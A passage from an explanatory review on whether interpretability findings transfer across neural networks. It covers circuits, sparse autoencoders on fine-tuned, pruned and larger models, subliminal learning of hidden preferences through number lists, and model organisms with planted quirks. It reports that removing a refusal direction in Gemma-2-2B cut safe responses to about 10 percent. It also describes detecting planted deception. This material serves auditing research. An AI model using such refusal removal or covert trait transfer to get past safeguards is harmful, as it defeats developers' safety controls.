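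Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, meaning that each worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in seven neither did. Counting each direction separately gives a higher success rate of 172 out of 272, or 63 percent.

Some failures to transfer were large. In one task, the network reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of a particular box. In the language network Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. The exception was continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform, where circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs of variants.

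High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. When the researchers mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about boxes, the method found one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found from arithmetic prompts alone had scored −0.17 on boxes, and the mixed circuit combined parts of the circuits for the two tasks.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take one mechanism for several. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia networks for a copying task, using sets of tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but this did not mean the networks used different mechanisms. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest network, a core that most of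 the circuits shared was enough for at least 99 percent of the performance. Even repeating the extraction on the same kind of tokens gave different circuits.

The method can apparently select from many sets of connections that work equally well. Makou and colleagues checked their tests on small transformers known to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests detected the difference.

The two studies are compatible. Rai and colleagues judged circuits mainly by whether they work on other prompts, which is the kind of test Makou and colleagues recommend. Makou's main task was a form of sequence copying, the one task where Rai's circuits always transferred. Makou and colleagues got similar results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, so copying may not be the only stable case.

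Both results make it harder to compare networks. If the circuits extracted from two networks differ, the networks may use different mechanisms. But the prompts may also have triggered different mechanisms that both networks have, or the extraction program may have picked different sets of connections that are equally good. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to use the same prompts in both networks, repeat each extraction, and check how much the circuits vary within a single network. Wang and colleagues did this last check for features by comparing two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

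Counting the connections two circuits share is a poor substitute for testing whether the circuits transfer. In Rai's study, the typical overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, where 1 means that the two circuits share all their connections.

### What two code networks share

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) started from a fixed list of things to look for, which avoided extracting a circuit for each behaviour. The July 2026 study compared two code-writing networks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 elements of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust.

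For each element, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it properly and 50 in which the word appeared in another role, such as in a comment. The main measurement was the share of the neurons active for the element that were not active for the word in another role. If 100 neurons respond to the loop and 80 of them also respond to the word in another role, the share is 0.2.

The study separates three questions:

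- **What gets its own neurons.** The networks largely agreed. When Wilam ranked the elements by this share, the correlation between the two networks was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- **Where the neurons are.** The share peaked in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 layers, but in layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32. Each network used roughly the same layers for both programming languages.
- **How activity builds up.** For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", many neurons were already active in Qwen's second and third layers. DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10, after which the number climbed steadily.

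Wilam concludes that content, but not its organisation, is universal. Networks do match moderately on content, in that they tend to give relatively many dedicated neurons to the same elements. Two networks could match in this way and still process a loop quite differently.

The differences in organisation may be partly an artefact of how Wilam counted active neurons. A neuron counted as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in either direction. Wilam used this threshold for every layer of both networks, although activations can be larger in one network or layer than in another. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passed. Wilam also tested whether the neurons matter by switching them off, but only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven elements tested, four gave clear results and two were marginal. For the seventh, "break", switching off the chosen neurons had less effect than switching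 off random ones.

The study compared only two networks, so it can't show whether the training data, the architecture or the seed caused the difference in location. Training data is a plausible cause, since the Pythia and Mamba models that Wang and colleagues studied were trained on the same text and had matching features at similar relative depths despite their different architectures. For now, a researcher who has studied Qwen could use its list of prominent elements to decide what to look for in DeepSeek, but would have to search for the right layers separately.

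## Networks derived from other networks, and small networks as stand-ins

Qwen and DeepSeek share no weights, but many other networks inherit their weights from an earlier one. They can also inherit its arbitrary details, as species inherited the genetic code.

### Fine-tuned, compressed and merged networks

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million networks on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language network from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Chatbots are also derived from other networks, since developers first train a base network to predict text and then fine-tune it into a chat version that follows instructions.

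There are several ways to derive one network from another:

| Method | What developers do | What the new network inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further | All the weights, which then change |
| Pruning | Set some weights to zero | The remaining weights |
| Quantisation | Store each weight less precisely | All the weights, rounded |
| Merging | Combine the weights of several networks | A mixture from several parents |
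| Distillation | Train a "student" on the outputs of a "teacher" | Behaviour, and weights only if the student starts as a copy |

A distilled student can therefore give the same answers as its teacher without computing them in the same way.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the networks' published descriptions, which list details such as licence, language and task. The descriptions of two networks fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent's. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so developers seem to change their copies in similar ways, for example by dropping languages other than English. This resembles convergence in addition to shared descent, but the descriptions give little information about what happens inside the networks.

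### A base network's autoencoder on its chat version

Unlike a network trained from a new seed, a fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's activations, so the parent's autoencoder has a good chance of working on it.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B also works on the chat version. They replaced the chat version's activations in a middle layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the network still predicted text. Its prediction error was 1.70 with the real activations, 1.78 with an autoencoder trained on the chat version, and 1.80 with one trained on the base version. Setting the activations to zero raised the error to 10.37. The base autoencoder explained 61 percent of the variance, compared with 69 percent for the chat autoencoder.

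These figures leave out unusually large activations, under 1 percent of the total, which the base autoencoder reconstructed very badly. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed the problem, whereas the chat autoencoder had needed 800 million. Reuse also worked on a small Qwen network but failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during fine-tuning. So it is worth measuring how much fine-tuning changed the weights before reusing an autoencoder.

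Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six newer pairs of base and chat networks. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, even in the base network. Switching to the chat network added only 2 to 3 percent, so the change in text caused more of the increase than the change in weights did.

However, the chat networks often used the same features differently. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat activations differed substantially, and calculated

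overlap = features active in both / features active in either

With 100 features active in each network and 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The measured values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

Refusal of harmful requests is an example. The researchers picked the 64 features that harmful instructions activated most, relative to harmless ones, in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They combined these features into a single direction and removed it from the network's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100 percent to about 10 percent. When they picked the 64 features using the base network instead, just five were the same, and the share fell only to about 70 percent.

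So a researcher could reuse the base network's list of features but would have to study the chat network to learn which ones produce refusal. A similar problem arises with human and mouse genes that have similar proteins but different control regions. Even the list needs some checking, because a good reconstruction can mislead, as McCann's test with random noise showed.

### Autoencoders on pruned networks

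Pruning can remove a large share of a network's weights. The simplest method deletes the smallest ones. A method called Wanda also considers how strong each weight's input usually is, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores on

score = |weight| · size of its input

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights in the main parts of Gemma-2-2B. In one middle layer, an autoencoder trained on the original model explained 87 percent of the variance in the pruned model's running total of activations, compared with 88 percent for a new autoencoder trained on the pruned model. For the output of the attention heads, the figures were 80 and 86 percent.

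Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found similarly small losses and concluded that existing autoencoders remain usable after Wanda has removed up to half the weights. But they also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing between, and for Gemma 3 1B it tells a different story:

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Variance the original autoencoder leaves unexplained | Perplexity |
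|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 1.1% | 64 |
| Half the weights removed with Wanda | 2.4% | 34,020 |
| Half removed, smallest first | 7.7% | Over 1,000,000 |

After pruning, the network could barely predict text, yet the autoencoder still reconstructed its activations almost perfectly. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a pruned network works as it did before. The results for Gemma 2 2B are more useful. When Wanda pruning removed 30 percent of the model's weights, its perplexity rose only from 410 to 489, and the unexplained variance from 26.7 to 28.3 percent.

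Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the pruned networks and matched their features with those from the original networks. In Gemma 3 1B, 67 percent of features seemed to survive after the researchers pruned 30 percent of the weights with Wanda. But two autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds matched on fewer than 4 percent of features. The researchers seem to have used the same seed for the autoencoders of the original and pruned networks. If so, the shared seed could explain much of the apparent survival, as it may have with Gemma Scope.

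Neither study tested quantised or merged networks, although quantised copies are common. Thirteen of Granite 3.1's eighteen direct descendants are quantised.

### Subliminal learning

Inherited weights also allow a stranger kind of transfer, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the usual procedure, here with owls as the example:

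1. Researchers instruct a network to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original network, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls far more than it did before, although its training data never mentioned them.

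*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the simplest version. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and it also has some extra outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting weights learns only to copy those extra outputs, and only on images of random noise, but it still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

An invented network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. Its tendency to name owls is w₁, and its tendency to write 654 is 2w₁ + w₂. Fine-tuning a teacher to name owls raises w₁ to 1, which also raises its tendency to write 654 to 2.

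A student with the same starting weights then learns to match that 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so w₁ rises twice as fast as w₂, and the student ends up with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. It has acquired most of the teacher's preference for owls by learning to match its tendency to write 654. If the student were instead a separately trained network, its tendency to write 654 might depend on w₂ alone. It would then match the teacher by raising w₂ to 2, and w₁ would stay at 0.

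Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, if Δ_T is the change in the teacher's weights and Δ_S is the student's first small change, then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

so the student doesn't start by moving away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't guarantee this for later steps.

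Descent preserves arbitrary details such as a link between owls and 654. Owls have nothing to do with 654, so a separately trained network is unlikely to develop the same link. In Sober and Steel's formula, p is close to zero, and a student is likely to share the link only if it inherited it.

The links might not always be arbitrary. A teacher that prefers cats could write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives, and any network trained on text about cats could pick up that association. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a network's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and add arbitrary ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma network and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama network. This is good evidence that arbitrary links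 can carry a preference, but it doesn't show that only arbitrary links do so in an ordinary network.

Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to a single direction in activation space. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's similarly. Removing the direction from the teacher eliminated nearly all the effect. Separately trained networks represent the same preference in different directions, which would explain why the numbers usually have little effect on them. But Hadley and Gultepe found no such shift in students whose teachers had received an instruction, so this explanation is still disputed.

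### How fragile the effect is, and whether it requires a shared start

Researchers often fine-tune by adding a small adapter to each matrix of weights instead of changing the matrix itself:

W_new = W + B · A

The matrices B and A are thin, and their shorter dimension is called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, a rank-1 adapter has only 2,000 numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that adapters cause it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found no such peak once they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1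 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Students with all their weights trained also acquired the preference when they had far more data, so adapters strengthen the effect but aren't necessary for it.

Nief and colleagues were right that the effect is fragile. In one test, they trained a Qwen student with its standard opening instruction, which states its name and maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with that instruction and in only 13 percent without it.

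Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared start isn't strictly necessary either. They compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students:

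| What teacher and student shared | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained network | 97%; 35.3 points | 86%; 9.6 points |
| Only the random starting weights | 47%; 6.0 points | 37%; 2.1 points |
| Only the training data (for Pythia, its order) | 16%; 1.9 points | 48%; 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%; 0.8 points | 37%; 2.5 points |

The effect was by far the largest when teacher and student came from the same trained network. Sharing only the random starting weights strengthened it in Pythia but not in OLMo. Much of the effect apparently depends on shared training rather than shared starting weights, as we would expect if arbitrary links also form during training. The small effects between unrelated networks suggest that some of the links are not arbitrary.

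Tang and colleagues also trained students to copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this training, teacher-student pairs from the same network had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the probabilities of animal names, so a student can learn the preference without any link between animals and numbers.

### Model organisms in AI safety

In AI safety, a "model organism" is a network that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study that flaw. For example, they might train a network to deceive users and then check whether their tools can detect the deception.

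A biological model organism such as yeast already has the genes that biologists study in it. An AI model organism usually starts with the weights of an ordinary network, and researchers then add the flaw they want to study. If a commercial network developed a similar flaw during normal training, the two flaws would have no common ancestor and usually no common cause. A mouse engineered to carry a disease mutation is a closer comparison, though it still shares the affected gene with people.

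It therefore matters whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) examined 61 networks, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers installed each quirk using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that networks with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

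They then tried four tools for reading a quirk from the activations. One was an activation oracle, a language network trained to answer questions about another network's activations. How well the tools worked depended heavily on the training method, and the best method often differed between quirks and between base networks. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into a stage of the network's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

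Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. The researchers used the networks to train 96 students, each built on a different base network from its teacher's to avoid subliminal learning. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in directly trained networks but only 16 percent in students, even though the students showed it about as often. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data leaves traces that make a quirk easier to find, and that students don't inherit these traces.

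All of these networks were small, with around a billion weights. But the study is strong evidence against judging a tool by a single model organism, because the order of the training data, the one purely random factor tested, made little difference to the results. Mixing in unrelated text, a common way to make the test more realistic, didn't reliably make quirks harder to find. It lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

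### Checking a stand-in

Researchers also use small networks as stand-ins for large ones without planting anything in them. Common pressures shape both, which is some reason to expect them to have similar features. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that small and large language networks represent text in very similar ways.

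Still, a small network can lack mechanisms that larger ones have, or behave differently in the same experiment. A one-layer transformer, for example, can't contain induction heads. Tang and colleagues trained student networks to copy a teacher's probabilities, and found that Pythia-160M could pass a preference to every larger Pythia network they tried, up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. Someone who tested only Pythia-160M as a student would have concluded that preferences rarely pass between networks of different sizes.

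A practical check is to study a finding in networks of several sizes, predict what it will look like in the next size up, and test the prediction. The timing of Trott's previous-token heads would be easier to predict this way than their layer. This check avoids the worst of the extrapolator's circle, because testing one prediction in a large network takes much less work than making the discovery there. It can still fail if something new appears only at the largest size.

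When flaws are planted, Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on networks that were made in many different ways, including by distillation, and that show the flaw equally often. This would show whether a tool depends on one training method, but every flaw in the test would still be artificial. Most of the tools also worked best when they could compare a network with a version that lacked the flaw, which may not exist for a commercial network.

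Researchers could also test tools on behaviours that ordinary training has produced, such as refusal. Anyone can confirm that a chat network refuses harmful requests, and Galichin and colleagues have identified features that control refusal in one such network. A tool that finds planted quirks but can't find refusal would be a poor choice for auditing commercial networks. But finding refusal would be only modest evidence in a tool's favour, because developers train networks to refuse on purpose, while a dangerous flaw might be rare and unintended.

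## How much reuse across networks speeds up interpretability

Interpretability, the study of how networks work on the inside, could help a company find a flaw that doesn't show in a network's answers, such as a hidden goal. But developers replace their leading networks quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a finding about one network doesn't hold in the next, researchers have to repeat the work on the new network before its release, or the company releases a network it understands less well than the old one.

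How much work researchers can avoid by reusing findings across networks depends, as in biology, on the share of findings that carry over and on how much effort it takes to check a finding compared with discovering it.

### Moving an autoencoder to a larger network

Autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so it would help to reuse them across networks. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved autoencoders between two sizes of the same network, using three pairs: Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

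Their stitches were affine maps, which multiply the activations by a matrix and add constants. One map goes up from the small network to the large one, and the other goes back down:

- up(h) = h · P↑ + b↑
- down(h) = h · P↓ + b↓

The researchers ran the same web text through both networks and trained each map to predict one network's activations from the other's. They also trained the two maps to undo each other.

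To use the small network's autoencoder on the large network, they bring the large network's activations down, apply the autoencoder, and bring the reconstruction back up. These three steps collapse into a single new autoencoder. If the old one has encoder matrix E, decoder matrix D, and constants b_E and b_D, the new one has

- encoder P↓ · E, with constants b↓ · E + b_E
- decoder D · P↑, with constants b_D · P↑ + b↑

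Suppose each network had one activation, and the large network's was always twice the small one's. Then P↓ would be 0.5 and P↑ would be 2. An encoder weight of 3 would become 1.5, and a decoder weight of 1 would become 2, so the feature would be as active as before and add twice as much to the reconstruction.

Real networks don't match this neatly, and the transferred autoencoders fitted poorly:

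| Pair | Variance unexplained in the small network | Variance unexplained in the large network after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% |

Part of the reason is geometric. Pythia-70M has 512 activations at each point and Pythia-160M has 768, so an autoencoder from the smaller network can read from and write to at most 512 of the larger network's dimensions.

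The transferred autoencoder was more useful as a starting point. With further training on Pythia-160M, it reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than an autoencoder that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation for the stitch, which was about 1 percent of that for a full training run.

The saving depends on someone having already trained the small autoencoder, which took about two thirds as much computation as the large one. A team that needed both would save roughly 18 to 30 percent of the total computation, but a team that needed only the large one would do better to train it from scratch. Chen and colleagues also didn't count the computation used to run the networks and collect activations, and for small autoencoders the stitch used more computation than it saved.

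All three pairs came from one family, so the two networks in each pair were trained on the same kind of text and split it into tokens the same way. The saving could well be smaller for a company whose next network has a new architecture and new training data.

### What transferred badly

The same maps can carry a single direction, such as a probe's, from one network to another. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but did badly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features restored nearly all their accuracy.

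A steering vector is a direction along which researchers push a network's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues made one for each of 20 European languages, by comparing a network's activations on 100 passages from the European Parliament with its activations on the English versions. They then used the vectors to make the Gemma networks answer English prompts in the other language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for four of the 20:

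| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Vectors for common languages generally transferred better than those for rare ones. The networks may represent rare languages differently, or the maps may work less well for those languages because the web text used to train the maps contained little Greek or Latvian. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their weaker results with vectors that make a network follow formatting instructions. Those vectors depend on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which were absent from the maps' training data.

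The researchers also compared features that respond to a sentence's structure with those that respond to its meaning. They had a language network rewrite each sentence five times with the same structure but different content. A feature active in the original and all five rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. The rest, such as a feature for animals, counted as semantic.

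In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger networks may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. The evidence is only correlational, but it fits the fact that an autoencoder from a smaller network can't cover the extra dimensions without further training.

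### The wait for new tools

Researchers who can't reuse an autoencoder have to train a new one or wait for someone else to. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2, on July 31, 2024, about a month after the first Gemma 2 networks came out. Llama Scope, a suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, came out about three months after that network.

More recent suites have taken longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) dates from December 19, nine months after Google published its report on Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) in May, about a year after Qwen3, the older of the two generations it covers. A nine-month wait would have taken up most of the time between the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku and that network's retirement.

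These delays also depend on when a team started and how much it cared about the result, so they don't show how long the training took. The DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features, lists autoencoders for Gemma 4 that David Chanin, an outside researcher, released in June 2026.

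The suites are also large. To make Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights, over 20 times as many as the five Gemma 3 networks have in total. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2*, the suite's technical paper, that they reused some of this work. They started the autoencoders for the chat networks from those for the base networks, and they built tools that span several layers from single-layer ones. But they started the base autoencoders from random weights, even though the team had also made the Gemma 2 suite, so they reused autoencoders only within a generation.

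### The price of labels

A new autoencoder's features have no labels. To label one, researchers usually collect passages that activate it and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. A second model then uses this description to predict which other passages will activate the feature. The description's score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, labelled 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B for about $50, spending $5 on writing the descriptions and $45 on scoring them. They had picked these features from about two million because each responded mainly to one language. Labelling all two million at the same price per feature would have cost nearly $200,000.

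The price of describing and scoring features varies a lot with the method. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), one description costs between about $0.0002 and $0.0035, depending mostly on which network writes it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) estimates that detailed scoring costs $3,600 per 100,000 features with a standard language network and $931 with a cheaper system. *Qwen-Scope* has about 37 million features, so scoring them all this way would cost roughly $350,000 to $1.3 million. A large company could easily pay that for each important network, but most university groups could not.

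Labels made with little effort are often poor, however. The typical description in Andrylie's study scored about 75 percent, when guessing would score 50 percent. The description of one feature specific to English mentioned idioms, filler words, and references to people, places and actions, which would fit much English text. A label also doesn't explain how the network computes or uses a feature.

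### When starting again is cheaper

In the cost model, reuse saves work only if v/c, the cost of a check relative to a discovery, is lower than s, the share of findings that carry over. Andrylie's figures make this condition hard to meet for labels. Suppose researchers have already matched a feature in a new network to one they labelled in an old network. They can reuse the old description instead of writing a new one, but they still have to score it, so v/c is 45/50, or 0.9. If fewer than 90 percent of descriptions carried over, it would be cheaper to label everything again.

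The table applies the model to three kinds of reuse over ten networks. It assumes that everything carries over (s = 1), so the speed-ups are upper limits:

| What researchers reuse | v/c | Speed-up over ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| An autoencoder, in a larger network of the same family | 0.5–0.7 | 1.4–1.8 |
| A base network's autoencoder, in fine-tuned copies | 0.006 | 9.5 |

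The last row comes from the Mistral-7B test, where reuse cut the tool's training from 800 million tokens to 5 million. Shared descent greatly reduced the training needed here, but researchers still have to study the chat network itself to learn which features produce refusal, as Galichin and colleagues found.

Automation can make reuse less worthwhile. Suppose a discovery made by hand takes 100 units of work, a check takes 10, and 60 percent of findings carry over. Over ten networks, reuse speeds up the work by a factor of about 1.8. If a program cuts discovery to 15 units but checks still take 10, reuse becomes slightly slower than starting again on each network. If automation reduced the work of checking by the same proportion, the factor would stay at 1.8, although each reused finding would save less work.

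So how much reuse speeds up the work depends on which part it makes easier. For labels, finding a description already takes less effort than testing it. Reuse can spare researchers the search, but they still have to test a finding if they want to know that it holds in the new network.

Reuse probably saves less time in interpretability than in biology. Biologists study mice partly because the equivalent experiments on people would be impossible or unethical, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can delete any part of it, observe the result, and restore the part a moment later. But companies keep the weights of most leading networks private, so outside researchers can't run these experiments on them. They have to learn what they can about those networks from open ones, much as biologists learn about people from mice.

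### Methods that carry over when facts don't

The cost model counts facts about particular networks, but methods and ideas may be more valuable. Researchers took years to learn how to train autoencoders and how to recognise an induction head. They can apply that knowledge to a new network straight away, even if it contains none of the features they found in earlier ones. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 autoencoders from random weights, but largely kept the training procedure from the Gemma 2 suite. Researchers who looked for induction circuits in Mamba already knew what these circuits do, which made them much easier to recognise in an unfamiliar architecture.

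Chen's steering vectors illustrate the difference. The Latvian vector from Gemma 2 9B was useless in the 2B network, but a new vector made there by the same procedure, from 100 new pairs of passages, produced Latvian half the time. In the 9B network, by contrast, a French vector made by that procedure worked only 9 percent of the time, while the one carried over from the 2B network worked 69 percent of the time.

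A trained tool can be partly a method and partly a fact. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 networks to describe features without example passages. They add a feature's direction to a copy's activations while it reads a fixed request, and the copy writes a description. The usual method has to run a large body of text through the network again for every new autoencoder.

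The best describer, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the existing description for 52 percent of a sample of features that it had not seen in training. It also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer. To use it on smaller Gemma 3 networks, Meng and colleagues trained an affine map like Chen's. The table compares it with describers made from the smaller networks themselves:

| Source of the features | Agreement, describer made from that network | Agreement, 27B describer with a map |
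|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 33% |

The borrowed describer did about as well as the others on the 1B network and only slightly worse on the 4B one, although it had seen no labelled features from either network and each of the others had trained on 24,000. However, both kinds of describer disagreed with the existing descriptions most of the time, but those descriptions came from another automatic method and may be wrong themselves. Meng and colleagues transferred the describer from a large network to smaller ones. They didn't test transfer from an old network to a more capable one, which a company preparing a release would need more often.

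A good method also makes transferring facts less valuable. In the cost model, it lowers c, the work needed to make a discovery in each new network, so reusing an old discovery saves less. Rapid progress in understanding new networks would therefore not be evidence that the networks share features.

Methods can become obsolete too. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited than before about designing new kinds of autoencoder but are still interested in using autoencoders to debug strange behaviour and trace circuits. If the field switched to a different tool, researchers might have to translate millions of labelled features into its terms or abandon them.

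### How far findings can add up

Some researchers expect much more from universality than these savings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that if similar features and circuits recur everywhere, researchers may be able to learn about the largest networks by studying very small ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues more broadly that behaviour shared by many different networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common, so a theory of it can be simpler than a full description of any one network.

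The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, is already a practical example of reuse across networks. Under the usual settings, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a rate that suits a small network may be wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find a good rate on a small, cheap network and use it on a large one.

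According to the paper, the theory will probably deal mostly with broad quantities such as the learning rate, which affects a whole network at once. Such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, so the paper leaves those to interpretability. It compares the theory to physics and interpretability to biology. It also acknowledges that nobody fully knows how widely networks converge, and that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure it. The paper's argument is convincing for regularities in training, but it gives little reason to expect a theory that predicts which features make a particular network refuse a request.

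*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how individual findings could build on one another. It asks researchers to answer three separate questions: whether a network uses the information found in its activations, what each part contributes, and how the parts work together. For instance, after researchers switch off an attention head, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head normally does little.

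Researchers should then test which parts of the explanation stay the same across seeds, tasks and network sizes. Networks may share an algorithm but carry it out with different components, as seems to happen in modular addition. In that case, the algorithm is worth carrying over to other networks, rather than the list of components.

Hu and colleagues also call for independent evidence before treating a mechanism inside a network as knowledge about the outside world. If a network trained on biological data appears to have found a new mechanism in cells, biologists still have to test it in cells. Hu and colleagues judge claims about other networks by whether the finding still holds when the network is changed.

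Their approach is compatible with the hope for a general theory, since such a theory would have to explain what stays the same across networks. It also suggests that progress may be slower than the number of published features implies, because most labels describe only what activates a feature. Researchers who apply such a label in a new network still don't know whether that network uses the feature or what it uses it for.

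### Abilities that older networks lacked

Reuse helps least with what is new in a network. Researchers can't have studied an ability in older networks that lacked it, and the newest abilities may include the most dangerous ones. Similarly, Google DeepMind says it covered all sizes of Gemma 3 because some behaviours appear only in large networks.

Chen's method shows how a transferred tool could miss something new. Before further training, the transferred autoencoder can't read some of the large network's dimensions. Further training removes this limit, but the features still moved less from their starting directions than those of an autoencoder trained from random weights. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the transferred features started close to where they needed to be, which is plausible for features that both networks share.

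However, they judged the finished autoencoders by explained variance, which a rare feature hardly affects. An autoencoder could explain 90 percent of the variance and still miss a feature active on one token in a million. An autoencoder trained from scratch could also miss that feature, and nobody has compared how often each kind misses features that the smaller network lacked.

Researchers also risk concentrating on whatever their old tools can find, as biologists have tended to neglect genes that exist only in humans. They could partly guard against this by examining the activations that a transferred autoencoder reconstructs badly, since a new ability might show up there. But much of what they found would not be new, because transfer can also fail for abilities that both networks have. The Greek steering vector, for example, failed to transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, although both networks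 could write Greek.
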